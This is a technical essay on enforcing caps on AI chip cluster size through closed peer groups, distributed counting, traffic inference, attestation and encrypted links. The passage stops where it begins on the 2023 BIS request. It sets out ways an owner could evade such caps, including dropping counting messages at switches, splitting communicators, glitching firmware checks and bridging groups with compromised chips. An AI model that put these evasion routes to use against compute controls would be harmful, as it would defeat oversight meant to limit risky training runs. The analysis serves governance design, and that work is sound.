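The number of peers each chip has does not determine how many chips its data can reach. Suppose 9,000 chips are each capped at eight peers. If they form a circle and each accepts the four chips before it and the four after it, data can travel from any chip to any other. If they instead form 1,000 groups of nine and each accepts only the other eight in its group, data cannot leave a group.

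The groups in the second arrangement are *closed*, meaning that each member's list of permitted peers, plus the member itself, forms the same set. A cap on peers limits the whole cluster only if the permitted groups are closed, or if the lists are shorter but include nothing outside the group. The cluster can then be no larger than the group, however it is wired.

A chip cannot confirm closure from its own list, but it can compare lists with each peer and refuse any whose list differs. If A accepts B only when their lists match, and B accepts C on the same condition, then C must be on A's list too. The same is true for a chain of any length, so local checks can enforce a limit on the whole cluster even though no chip has a map of it. The chips need to compare only a short digest of each list, but they must also authenticate that each digest comes from a genuine chip with unaltered firmware.

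If a cap only limits the number of peers, without fixing which ones they are, there are no peer lists to compare. Repair is a more practical difficulty, because when a spare replaces a failed chip, every member needs the new list, and someone with authority over the lists has to approve it.

A group must also be closed on every fast path. On most Nvidia systems the GPU has no record of where its network card sends data, so a group closed only on NVLink would still be open through the host. Optical switches can close a group physically, at least within the scale-up network. Jouppi and colleagues note that these switches can isolate customers' jobs as if by an air gap. But the operator's software controls the switches' mirrors and can reconnect two groups in milliseconds.

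### Identical processors in a ring

Without fixed lists, the chips would have to determine the size of their cluster by exchanging messages. Computer scientists have studied this problem since about 1980, usually in the simplest possible network, a ring. The basic impossibility result rests on these assumptions:

- All the processors run the same program and begin in the same state.
- None has a name or number, and none has a special role.
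- The program is deterministic, so it makes no random choices.
- Nobody has told the processors the size of the ring, and the program must work on rings of different sizes.
- Every processor must eventually stop and give the right answer.

Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that under such conditions no program can choose a leader, a single processor with a special role. Itai and Rodeh apply her argument to counting in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. A program that stops with the correct answer on a ring of N processors must be wrong on a ring of 2N.

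Attiya, Snir and Warmuth prove a stronger version in *Computing on an Anonymous Ring*. Suppose identical processors start in the same state and work in rounds, sending and receiving messages at the same time. In the first round every processor sends the same messages, so every processor receives the same messages and moves to the same new state. The same happens in every later round. A processor in a ring of 64 therefore goes through the same states as one in a ring of 10,000. If the first stops and outputs 64, the second does too, so no such program can be right for even two different ring sizes.

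The same reasoning applies to identical chips in a torus, since every position has the same surroundings. More rounds of messages don't help, because a message that has travelled all the way round the ring looks like any other.

Processors could pick random numbers to use as names, and Itai and Rodeh show that this works if the ring's size is already known to be at least N and less than 2N. A message that travels 2N − 1 places then visits every processor and returns to its sender exactly once. Without a range of this kind, they prove that no program on a ring without a common clock can both stop and guarantee any fixed chance of being right, however small. To prove this, they consider a small ring whose processors make certain random choices, stop and report its size. In a long enough ring, some stretch of processors will almost certainly make the same choices and report the same number,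 which is wrong for the longer ring. A program can reach the right answer with high probability if it doesn't have to announce that it has finished, but a chip that uses the count to decide whether to allow a connection must detect when the count is final.

### What identities and forwarding add

A single distinct processor, called a leader, removes this obstacle. On a ring, the leader can send out a count that each processor increases by one before passing it on, and the number that comes back is the ring's size. Michail, Chatzigiannakis and Spirakis (2012), in *Naming and Counting in Anonymous Unknown Dynamic Networks*, prove that a leader makes counting possible in any fixed, connected network of otherwise identical processors, in time proportional to the network's size. *Efficient Counting and Simulation in Content-Oblivious Rings* (2026) gives a method in which processors send only blank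 pulses, and each one still obtains the ring's size and its own distance from the leader.

Counting chips takes longer when the connections between them change. *Computing in Anonymous Dynamic Networks Is Linear* (2022) proves that when a network always stays connected but may change in every round, counting n processors with a leader can take at least 2n − 6 rounds, or 19,994 rounds for 10,000 chips. Chips linked by Google's optical switches are easier to count because the switches normally keep one layout for a whole job.

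Real accelerators are not anonymous, because manufacturers can give each one a unique identity. The impossibility results therefore don't rule out a chip finding the size of its cluster. They show that the chip can't do this from wiring alone and needs messages passed on by other members, together with either identities or a specially marked device.

If every chip has a unique identity, each could send its neighbours a record listing its own identity and theirs, and pass on each new record it receives once. When a chip has a record from every identity that appears in any record, its map is complete, and the number of records is the size of the network. Another method avoids sending every record to every chip. The chips form a tree, each chip adds itself to the totals from the branches below it, and the chip at the root gets the total for the whole network.

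Both methods take time because information can move only one hop per round. *Locality in distributed graph algorithms* formally states that, in t units of time, a processor with its own identity can collect data only from within distance t. Records from the farthest chips take 16 rounds to arrive in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus and 5,000 rounds in a ring of 10,000 chips.

### Silent members

These methods also assume that every member follows the program. In the two-hall example, a single fast link joins two halls of 50,000 chips each. Suppose the devices at the ends of that link pass on training data but drop all records used for counting, and omit each other from their own records. The count in each hall then produces a map of 50,000 chips that looks complete and consistent. If the devices are switches, the operator can do this without altering any accelerator.

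Authenticated identities prevent anyone from adding invented chips to the count. But an operator who wants to evade a cap would instead hide chips, and can do so by not letting them identify themselves. A count of authenticated identities is therefore reliable only as a minimum.

Computer scientists have tried to estimate the size of networks with *Byzantine* members, which may break the rules in any way. *Network Size Estimation in Small-World Networks under Byzantine Faults* (Chatterjee, Pandurangan and Robinson, 2021) begins with a simple method that doesn't need identities. Each member flips a coin until it lands heads and records the number of flips. The members then pass on the highest number they have received. With n members, the highest number is usually near the base-2 logarithm of n, which is about 13 for 10,000 members. One Byzantine member can ruin the estimate by reporting a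 huge number or by blocking the true maximum.

Better methods exist for networks in which every large group of members has many connections to the rest. This property is measured by *vertex expansion*. Every set containing at most half the members has a ratio of outside members directly connected to the set to members inside it, and the vertex expansion is the lowest of these ratios. *Byzantine-Resilient Counting in Networks* (2022), by the same three researchers, proves that no method can give a reasonable estimate when expansion is too low. The two halls are an extreme case, since one hall has 50,000 chips and a single connection outside, so the expansion is at most 1/50,000.

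When expansion is high, their methods tolerate many Byzantine members, but the resulting estimate is too rough to enforce a cap on cluster size. Most of the members that follow the rules estimate the logarithm of n to within a constant factor. If that factor were two, a cluster of 10,000 chips could appear to have anywhere from 100 to 100 million chips.

Closed groups avoid this problem because they don't require a count. A chip in such a group blocks fast communication with any device that doesn't return a matching list, so an operator who stops part of a cluster from responding also cuts that part off from fast communication with the group.

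## Estimating the number of participants from traffic

An operator can stop chips from responding to a count, but a chip that helps train a model still has to contribute its gradients, which go into the sums that every other chip receives. A chip might therefore be able to estimate the size of its job from the data it exchanges, without cooperation from hidden chips. Whether this works depends mostly on how the software carries out an all-reduce.

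### Ring arithmetic

In the ring all-reduce described earlier, each of N chips holds a list of M bytes and cuts it into N pieces of M/N bytes. Adding up the pieces takes N − 1 steps, after which each chip holds one finished piece with contributions from all N chips. Passing the finished pieces round the ring takes another N − 1 steps.

The whole operation takes 2(N − 1) steps. Each chip sends one piece per step, so it sends 2M(N − 1)/N bytes in total and receives the same amount. The last two columns below use the 256 MB of gradients from the small model described earlier.

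| Chips in the ring | Steps | Sent by each chip | Size of each piece | Total sent by each chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1.5M | 64 MB | 384 MB |
| 8 | 14 | 1.75M | 32 MB | 448 MB |
| 64 | 126 | 1.969M | 4 MB | 504 MB |
| 1,024 | 2,046 | 1.998M | 250 KB | 511.5 MB |

The total is nearly useless for estimating the size of large rings because it can never exceed 2M. *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce* (2026) describes this limit as a strength of the method, since adding workers barely increases each worker's load. Doubling a ring from 1,024 chips to 2,048 raises the total by 0.05%, or about 250 KB in this example. Firmware would also need to know M to use the total.

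Small differences in how software packs the data can change the traffic per chip by more than a difference in ring size does. NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, has a mode called LL128 that adds 8 bytes of flags to every 120 bytes of data. In that mode, each chip in a ring of eight sends 1.867M, exactly what it would send in a ring of 15 without the flags. Each chip in a ring of 16 sends 2M, which is more than it would send in a ring of any size without the flags.

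The number of pieces a chip sends is much better evidence of the ring's size, N. A chip that sends 14 equal pieces in one all-reduce belongs to a ring of eight, whatever M is. In general, N is one more than half the number of pieces.

Distinguishing the individual steps would require faster counters than NVML now offers. The 256 MB all-reduce takes about 0.6 milliseconds at NVLink's one-way rate of 900 GB/s, and about 5 milliseconds at a network card's 100 GB/s. NVML readings are about 100 milliseconds apart, so all 2,046 steps would fall within one or two sampling intervals.

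### Fixed-size slots in NCCL

Real software also divides the data differently. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines the source code of version 2.19 of the NCCL library, which first splits the data among several parallel channels. Each channel has a fixed-size buffer, usually with eight slots, and each slot holds 512 KiB in the mode for large transfers. If a channel's share doesn't fit in the buffer, NCCL repeats the whole ring procedure for each portion in turn.

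This hides most of the signal when M is large. If there is one channel and every piece fills one slot, a chip would send about 850 pieces for 256 MB of gradients in a ring of eight and about 960 in a ring of 64, all the same size. Like the total volume, the count changes little as the ring grows. The pieces would become smaller than a slot only above about 490 chips.

Activity inside the GPU does still depend on N. In each run of the procedure, the GPU adds its own numbers to the first N − 1 pieces it receives and stores the next N − 1 unchanged. Firmware that could follow NCCL's program step by step could count the additions before each switch from adding to storing. Link counters don't distinguish the pieces that are added to from those that are only stored.

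Operators have good reason to avoid a flat ring (a single ring through every chip) in the cases where it would reveal the most. A chip can't start a step until the previous piece has arrived, and Hu and colleagues put the delay at about 6 microseconds per hop in the large-transfer mode. Over 2,046 steps, the delay adds up to about 12 milliseconds, more than twice the time a 100 GB/s network card needs to move the data.

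### Trees and two-level schemes

NCCL's main alternative is a tree. Chips at the bottom send their lists to a parent, which adds them to its own and sends the result up. The chip at the top ends up with the full sum, and the chips then pass it back down. A chip with two children sends M bytes up and 2M down, and a chip at the bottom sends only M.

To balance the load, NCCL uses two trees at once, each for half of the data, and arranges them so that a chip with children in one normally has none in the other. The branches run between servers, and the GPUs inside each server form a chain. With one GPU per server, a typical chip therefore sends 1.5M in one tree and 0.5M in the other. This totals 2M for any large N, and the chip has at most four peers. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of N, to roughly 20 for 1,024 chips and 40 for a million. Misjudging the tree's height by one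 level would change the estimate of N by a factor of two.

*Snoopie* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing data between GPUs, reports a test of NCCL's tree and ring methods on eight GPUs in one server. With the tree method, the GPUs at the two ends of the chain exchanged less data than the six between them. With the ring method, all eight exchanged nearly equal amounts. Low traffic under the tree method is therefore evidence that a GPU is at an end of the chain, but a GPU in the middle would exchange the same amount of data however long the chain was.

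In one older method, recursive doubling, traffic volume does reveal N. Each chip exchanges its whole list with a different partner in every round, so a group of 1,024 chips needs ten rounds and each chip sends 10M. *Optimizing Allreduce Operations for Modern Heterogeneous Architectures with Multiple Processes per GPU* (2025) explains that software uses this method only for small amounts of data because it sends so much.

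The same paper describes a two-level scheme that suits large clusters. Take 1,024 chips in 128 servers of eight:

1. The eight chips in each server carry out the first half of a ring all-reduce. Each ends up with one eighth of the list, summed over its server, and has sent 0.875M.
2. Each chip runs an all-reduce on that eighth with the 127 chips that hold the same eighth in other servers. As a ring, this takes 254 steps, and each chip sends 0.248M.
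3. The eight chips share their finished pieces inside the server, and each sends another 0.875M.

The total is 1.998M, the same as in a flat ring, but 1.75M of it crosses NVLink in 14 steps. The chip's NVLink traffic matches that of an eight-chip ring whether the job uses two servers or 2,000. Only the second stage provides evidence about other servers, and on most Nvidia systems that stage is hidden behind the network card.

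### Switches that do the addition

Nvidia's SHARP technology moves the addition into the switches. Each chip sends its list towards the switches, which add the lists together and send back the sum. In the ideal case, a chip sends M bytes and receives M bytes whether N is 8 or 8,000, and there are no ring steps to count.

In the NVLink version, the amount each GPU sends depends slightly on the number of GPUs. According to *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026), each GPU handles one share of the list and requests its sum from the switch. The switch forwards the request to all participating GPUs, adds their replies and returns the result. The GPU then broadcasts its finished share to the others. Each GPU therefore sends its full list of size M once, plus one share of size M/N, for a total of 1.125M with eight GPUs and 1.014M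 with 72.

The ratio of data sent to data received is a stronger clue when software runs only a reduce-scatter, the first half of an all-reduce. By the formulas in *INC-MoE* (2026), each of N chips then sends N − 1 times as much as it receives, or 7 to 1 for eight chips and 71 to 1 for 72. But the second half, an all-gather, has the opposite ratio, and training that spreads parameters over many chips uses both, so a slow counter would mix their traffic. Even a clean reading would cover only the chips whose data the switches combine, at most 72 on a 72-GPU rack if SHARP runs only on NVLink.

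Operators can have a performance reason to use these methods, even if they have nothing to hide. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) measured NCCL between servers at 191 GB/s with a plain ring and 364 GB/s with NVLink SHARP inside the servers and a tree between them. In those tests, NCCL used the faster combination for transfers of 4 MiB or more and an ordinary tree for smaller ones. SHARP also exists for InfiniBand switches, so switches can do the addition both inside and between servers.

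### One group among several

Even a perfect reading of an all-reduce gives only the size of one group, which may be a small part of the job. In an example from a draft IEEE report on AI networks, a job runs on 1,024 chips, with 8-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 8 copies of the model. Each chip takes part in two kinds of all-reduce, both with eight members, and passes data along the pipeline. By the draft's formula, each chip has at most 15 peers.

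A chip that measured the sizes of both groups correctly could multiply them and get 64. That product would leave out the 16 pipeline stages, because a chip in a middle stage exchanges data only with the stages before and after its own. If the owner doubled both the number of layers and the number of stages, the job would grow from 1,024 to 2,048 chips, but the traffic at that chip could stay the same.

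Traffic volume is better evidence of the model's size than of the number of participants. In *MonkeyTree* (2026), data parallelism accounts for most of the training traffic that leaves the servers, and its volume is proportional to the model's size. For GPT-3 on 128 GPUs, data-parallel traffic is 29 times the pipeline traffic. The model's size may be worth knowing for someone worried about large training runs, but it does not help enforce a cap on the number of peers.

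### The number that software supplies

The training program supplies NCCL with the number of members, n, in each group of GPUs (a communicator), so NCCL doesn't have to infer it from traffic. Nvidia's benchmark for NCCL also takes n as an input. According to the forum thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, the benchmark multiplies the measured speed of an all-reduce by 2(n − 1)/n to estimate the load on the links.

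A GPU loads the communicator's description into its on-chip memory whenever an operation starts, so firmware might find the number of participants there. But the operator's software writes that description, so the number could be false.

Dividing a job into small communicators can hide its size without any false numbers. If the 1,024 chips form a block of 8 × 8 × 16, they can get the full total by adding their gradients along each dimension in turn, as with the rows and columns of the grid described earlier. Each chip then belongs to three communicators, the largest of which has 16 members, so firmware that checked the largest n would report 16.

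### Traffic records from every switch

The size of a job is much easier to find with records from the whole network. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, did this for a cloud platform whose operator had no access to its customers' settings. Their system takes one minute of switch records, each listing a source, a destination and an amount of data. It puts GPUs that exchange data in the same set and merges sets that share members. Switches don't record traffic inside a server, so the system also uses the platform's hardware map to join sets that occupy the same servers.

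The method found 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed them with the customers. Like the earlier search over cables, it looks for a connected component, but it uses traffic to decide which chips are connected. It therefore gives the number of chips in a job rather than the number of chips reachable over the network.

The system can also tell data-parallel from pipeline traffic. It classified every pair of GPUs correctly in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, but only after using the links between pairs to correct its first guesses. Those guesses, which treat each pair separately, were 96% accurate with one minute of data. A single chip with access to its own connections could perhaps do something similar, but it could not assemble the sets without records from the other chips.

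### Workload classifiers

A separate line of research uses hardware measurements to identify what kind of program a chip is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) considers what cloud companies could learn about their customers' work this way, and cites classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on data from an MIT supercomputer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats the figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the classifiers were distinguishing between ten types of AI model. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) uses the same data, and its task is also to identify the type of model, from about 60 seconds of GPU measurements per job.

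Heim and colleagues warn that the test programs were more uniform than real customers' work, and that an error rate of 5% might be too high for reports to a regulator. They suggest the number of accelerators as one input for recognising large training runs, but they don't try to infer it, since a cloud company already has it in its billing records.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a classifier much more thoroughly. They ran 162 programs a total of 1,404 times on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Once a second, they recorded nine readings from NVML: power, temperature, two clock speeds, three measures of processor and memory use, and PCIe traffic in each direction. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then classified each 30-second stretch as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged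 about 3% of the stretches that were not training. It usually did well on kinds of disguised training that were absent from its training data, but its accuracy fell to 43% in the hardest case.

The classifier predicts only whether a GPU is training. No server in the study had more than eight GPUs, so the data contain no large clusters. Rahman and Tajdari write that the classifier learned to recognise NVLink traffic, but none of its nine readings measures NVLink, so any such effect must be indirect. Their physical explanation for its success is that training takes about three times as much computation per token as running a finished model, a ratio that is the same on one chip as on 10,000.

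Firmware could use a classifier like this to decide when a limit on peers should apply, provided the operator cannot falsify the readings. The firmware would still need another way to count the peers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether a classifier can detect that a training run exceeds a given amount of computing.

Measuring from outside the chip removes the need to trust its software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. From five seconds of data, their classifier separated training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stood out mainly because power use dips briefly during the optimiser's update. All the recordings came from one GPU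 working alone, so they don't show whether power use changes with cluster size.

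## Checking who is at the other end of a link

A closed group of chips works only if each member can verify that a matching peer list came from a genuine chip with unaltered firmware. Labels such as the cluster UUID can't prove this, because an administrator's software can write them. Cryptography can prove a chip's identity. By late 2026 Nvidia sold most of the necessary parts, although it designed them to keep customers' data private rather than to limit cluster size.

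### Keys, certificates and challenges

The method relies on pairs of keys. A device keeps its private key secret and lets anyone have the matching public key. Only the private key can produce the device's signature on a message, but anyone with the public key can check it. Suppose chip A wants to check chip B:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives B a private key that no other chip has. The maker also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips.
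2. A sends B a challenge, a random number that A has never used before.
3. B signs a reply that contains the challenge and a description of B's firmware. A recording of an earlier reply would contain the wrong number.
4. A checks the maker's signature on the certificate and B's signature on the reply, and compares the firmware with a list of approved versions.
5. The two chips agree on a temporary secret key and use it to encrypt everything they send each other.

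B can check A in the same way. Without the last step, an operator could let B answer the challenge and then connect a different device to the cable. B's signature must therefore also cover the values the chips use to compute the temporary key. No other device can then read the traffic or insert data undetected.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how an Nvidia H100 proves its identity to software in a protected virtual machine on the host. Nvidia burns a unique key into fuses in each GPU, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. At startup, the GPU derives a second key from the fused key and measurements of its firmware, and it signs reports with this second key. The measurements are hashes, short fingerprints that change if the firmware changes.

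The software then follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case the driver supplies a false one, and checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked. The signed report has 64 measurement records, which the software compares with reference values from Nvidia. A mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

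Much of the firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues pieced together this account from intercepted messages, open-source drivers and patents. Attestation can prove that a chip runs firmware that Nvidia approved, but a rival government would still need a way to find out what that firmware does.

Nvidia encrypts the session with AES-GCM, a standard method, using 256-bit keys. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain that the sender attaches a tag to each message and the receiver recomputes it, so any change in transit causes a mismatch. Each side also keeps a counter that changes how each message is encrypted. The receiver uses its own counter, so a copy of an old message fails the check.

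### What Nvidia sells in late 2026

When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia had suggested that Blackwell GPUs might encrypt NVLink but had published no details. The feature is now available as part of Nvidia's confidential-computing mode. The B200 and B300 servers added NVLink encryption, and the Vera Rubin rack enlarged the protected group from eight GPUs to 72:

| System | GPUs in one protected group | Encrypted NVLink |
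|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 servers | 8 | No |
| B200 and B300 servers | Up to 8 | Yes |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | Yes |

NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on the older servers to improve performance. A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to obtain. According to another thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink at close to full speed. A user in that thread reports working eight-GPU B200 systems.

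NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin rack as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, and VentureBeat reports that the encryption covers the entire NVLink network. NVIDIA says the rack is in full production. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company also extended confidential computing to its 72-GPU Grace Blackwell racks and eight-GPU Rubin servers.

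Switches can prove their identity too. Attestation on the H100 and H200 servers covers the four NVLink switches as well as the eight GPUs. An NVLink switch manual from NVIDIA (2026) lists attestation through both SPDM, the protocol the GPUs use, and a separate security chip called a TPM.

The slowdown seems small. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, confidential computing reduced the throughput of a B300 server by 1% to 7.5%. The test ran an already trained model with 397 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much confidential computing would slow training. NVIDIA attributes the slowdown to sending work and data securely from the host to the GPU, and does not list NVLink encryption as a cause.

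### Whom the protection is meant to stop

Confidential computing protects a customer from the company that runs the hardware, whereas a cap on cluster size has to restrain the customer or owner. In the "bare metal" version that Nvidia launched in October 2026, the customer controls a whole server. Nvidia states that the customer's host software and administrators "remain trusted", but those administrators might want to evade a cap.

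An owner can also leave the mode off. Gu and colleagues describe it as a stored setting that takes effect when the GPU next resets. To enforce a cap, the firmware would have to require authentication at all times. The hardware would also need *rollback protection*, which stops an owner from reinstalling older firmware that lacks this requirement.

Encryption also doesn't control what a chip does with data after receiving it. An authenticated GPU decrypts the data, and the owner's program can then copy it to the host. The GPU encrypts that copy, but software in the virtual machine holds the key, so it can decrypt the data and forward it to any other computer. The GPU has authenticated the virtual machine but has no record of any chips beyond it.

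One existing restriction resembles a closed group. For containers, a common way to package software, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires the operator to assign all GPUs on a host to a single protected virtual machine. On an eight-GPU server, this fixes which GPUs belong to the NVLink group but leaves the path through the host open.

### Forming an encrypted cluster in seven steps

Petrie and Aarne designed their protocol to let outsiders control an owner's chips. In their design, each accelerator has a *guarantee processor*, a small processor that checks how the accelerator is used and whose design outsiders can inspect. In the stronger version, the guarantee processor controls an *interlock*, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter the accelerator. A tamper-resistant enclosure protects them.

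To form a cluster, the chips go through these steps:

1. The owner declares a graph of the chips that may communicate, with a unique identifier for each chip. The links have a direction, so permission for A to send to B doesn't include permission for B to send to A.
2. Each guarantee processor finds its own chip in the graph and lists the chips to which it needs to send data.
3. It obtains the public keys of those chips, either from an outside body that must approve the list or from a table stored locally.
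4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key and sends out the copies.
6. Each recipient decrypts its copy with its private key. It may also check that the sender has approval to communicate with it.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

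In a ring of four chips, for example, A sends only to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. The graph has four links, and each chip needs one key for sending and one for receiving. If every chip can send to every other, the graph has twelve links and each chip needs three keys for receiving, but still only one for sending.

Petrie and Aarne give each sender a single session key because AI programs often send the same data to many chips. A fully connected group of 72 chips therefore needs 72 session keys, compared with 2,556 if every pair had its own. But because all of a sender's recipients share its key, an attacker who breaks into one of them can read everything the sender transmits to the others and forge messages in the sender's name. To make forgery harder, a sender could occasionally use its private key to sign a digest of what it has sent.

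An ordinary switch can forward encrypted packets without keys, so nobody needs to trust it to keep the data secret. A switch that adds up data in transit, as with Nvidia's SHARP, has to decrypt the data, add it and encrypt the result again, because adding two numbers encrypted with AES-GCM does not produce the encrypted sum. Petrie and Aarne would therefore give such a switch its own guarantee processor and make it a full member of the group. A chip that receives only sums then depends on the switch to refuse data from outsiders.

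### Outside approval or a local table

If an outside body supplies the keys, each guarantee processor sends it a list of intended recipients. The body returns the public keys with a certificate of approval, which can include limits on time or bandwidth. It can combine the lists to work out the cluster's layout without receiving the model, the training data or the code. Petrie and Aarne suggest that this could provide useful transparency between countries.

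Still, the layout may reveal how a company trains its models. In the earlier example of a job on 1,024 chips, each chip has at most 15 peers, so the graph has at most 15,360 links. Their pattern would show the groups for tensor and data parallelism and the stages of the pipeline. The owner could hide this pattern by requesting permission for every chip to send to every other. Only the group's membership and size would then be visible, but the graph would have 1,047,552 links, and the chips would have to encrypt a copy of a session key for each one. An owner who kept the same group for many jobs might need to do this only once.

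Disclosure lets the outside body refuse a cluster that is too large, but only if the body examines the requests together. If 9,000 chips form a circle and each asks to communicate with eight others, every request looks small. To find the full cluster, the body would need to merge overlapping lists, as in the earlier search through traffic records. It could also refuse to approve chips it no longer trusts.

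In return, the owner becomes dependent on the body. If the body's service fails, no new cluster can form. A government that controls the body could also block a rival's projects for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

A local table avoids this dependence and discloses nothing. Petrie and Aarne expect the manufacturer to supply it in most cases, and note that Nvidia already supports attestation checks on systems with no outside connection. For agreements between several countries, they suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that others can compare the tables.

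But a table of genuine chips does not limit cluster size. All the chips in an oversized cluster could be listed in it, so the guarantee processors would need a separate rule on the number of members. Counting the chips in the declared graph is not enough, since an owner could give different graphs to different chips. To apply the closed-group condition, the chips would also have to compare digests of their graphs when they exchange keys, which is not one of the seven steps. A local table can also become outdated, and would then still list chips that someone has since broken into.

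In Nvidia's usual online check, the software queries Nvidia's service about every certificate in the chain, including the one for the individual GPU. Nvidia could therefore learn that someone is checking a particular chip, but not which other chips it communicates with.

Rival states may find the local version easier to accept because it gives no outsider a veto or a view of the cluster. However, it relies on the firmware and hardware alone to enforce the limit. Outside approval adds a second check on the declared layout, but it still relies on the guarantee processors to block any connection outside that layout.

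### The cost of encrypting every byte

To estimate the cost of encryption, Petrie and Aarne use an H100 that performs 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers. AES with a 256-bit key processes data in 14 rounds. At about four operations per byte in each round, this comes to 56, which they round to 50. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75 operations per byte. The H100's NVLink connections carry 900 GB/s, so the share of the chip's capacity is

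(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 0.034,

or about 3%. The 900 GB/s figure covers both directions, which is appropriate because a chip must encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. By the same method, encrypting 128 GB/s of PCIe traffic would take about 0.5%. Encrypting all traffic to and from the GPU's own memory, at 3,000 GB/s, would take 11%.

The result is an order-of-magnitude estimate and doesn't mean that training would run 3% slower. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second only in circuits built for matrix multiplication, which are unsuited to AES. Petrie and Aarne offer the percentage as a rough share of computing power, energy or board space, and they prefer dedicated encryption hardware. For a Rubin GPU, which performs 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit formats, the same calculation gives about 1.5% at the 3,600 GB/s on Nvidia's NVLink page, or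 1.3% at the 3,000 GB/s in the finished rack's specification. The share is smaller than the H100's because arithmetic speed has grown faster than link speed.

Encryption doesn't have to add much delay either. AES-GCM encrypts data by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, which it generates from the key and a counter. A chip can generate these bits before the data is ready, which leaves only the combining step, and that is very fast. The chip can send the authentication tag separately, a little later.

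Petrie and Aarne suggest that an interlock too slow to process all the traffic could authenticate a pseudo-random part of it. The two chips could use a shared secret to choose which packets need a valid tag, so a forger would not know which ones will be checked. If they checked 1% of packets, a single forged packet would have a 99% chance of passing, but the chance of a thousand forged packets all passing would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The 256 MB all-reduce described earlier contains more than 60,000 packets of 4 KB, so an outside chip would be very unlikely to take part in training undetected.

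Random checks are much weaker against short messages, and they don't keep the data secret. An unauthorised chip could still read unencrypted gradients from the link, although it could not reliably send back its own gradients. A rule that depends on outsiders being unable to read the data therefore needs full encryption.

### From a minimum to a maximum

A successful handshake proves that a device holds a certified key, was running approved firmware at the time, and shares the session key. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, this firmware cannot change until the next reset, and a reset destroys the session keys. A chip that restarted with different firmware would therefore have to repeat the handshake.

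If a chip has authenticated ten different accelerators, its cluster has at least eleven members. There could be more, since the chip may also receive data from devices it has not authenticated, and its peers may have peers of their own. The count is a maximum only if the members form a closed group and each one refuses unauthenticated traffic on every path by which data can enter or leave.

An interlock at the accelerator's only entrance would cover all these paths. Petrie and Aarne think a modified network card would be easier to add to existing systems, but in a 72-GPU rack the NVLink traffic never passes through a network card. Such a card could control connections between racks, but the GPUs or NVLink switches would have to enforce the rule within each rack.

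The path to the host is harder to close because an accelerator needs it to receive programs and training data. Either the host must also be an authenticated member that does not forward data to outsiders, or the path must be slow enough to be a poor substitute for a direct connection to another accelerator.

Even a complete set of rules fails if an owner can alter the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur place sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of Nvidia's protection. That exclusion may be acceptable for a cloud customer, but a chip's owner can keep the chip in a laboratory for as long as an attack takes. One known attack disturbs the voltage just as the chip checks the signature on its firmware, so that the chip accepts an unauthorised version. An attacker who extracted a chip's private key could also let many devices answer under one identity, which would make the cluster look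 smaller.

Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures that detect a break-in, for example with a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical resistance changes when someone cuts it. A battery keeps the sensors working while the chip is unplugged. If the enclosure detects an attack, it could erase the keys or apply a destructive voltage to the chip. But they think a nation state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find the cost per chip hard to estimate.

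The attacker might not need to compromise many chips. A few compromised chips could join separate groups into one cluster, which is a danger for any scheme that uses encrypted links to limit how many accelerators can connect, such as the one O'Gara and colleagues describe. For example, 100 compromised chips could connect 100 groups of 72, or 7,200 chips. Each compromised chip would have to carry all the traffic between its own group and the others. With a 100 GB/s network card, exchanging the gradients of a model with 100 billion parameters would take about four seconds per training step.

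## Choosing the form of the limit

Once chips can authenticate one another, a designer has to decide what rule they should enforce. The rule could fix which peers a chip may have, fix only how many, or restrict how much data leaves a group of chips regardless of their identities. The choice determines which kind of cluster size the rule limits, who has to approve changes, and how much trouble a broken chip causes.

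### The 2023 request for proposals

In October 2023, while tightening export controls on advanced AI chips, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public for technical ways to keep buyers from combining many controlled chips to train large models with worrying capabilities. BIS could then exempt chips with such a safeguard from the controls.

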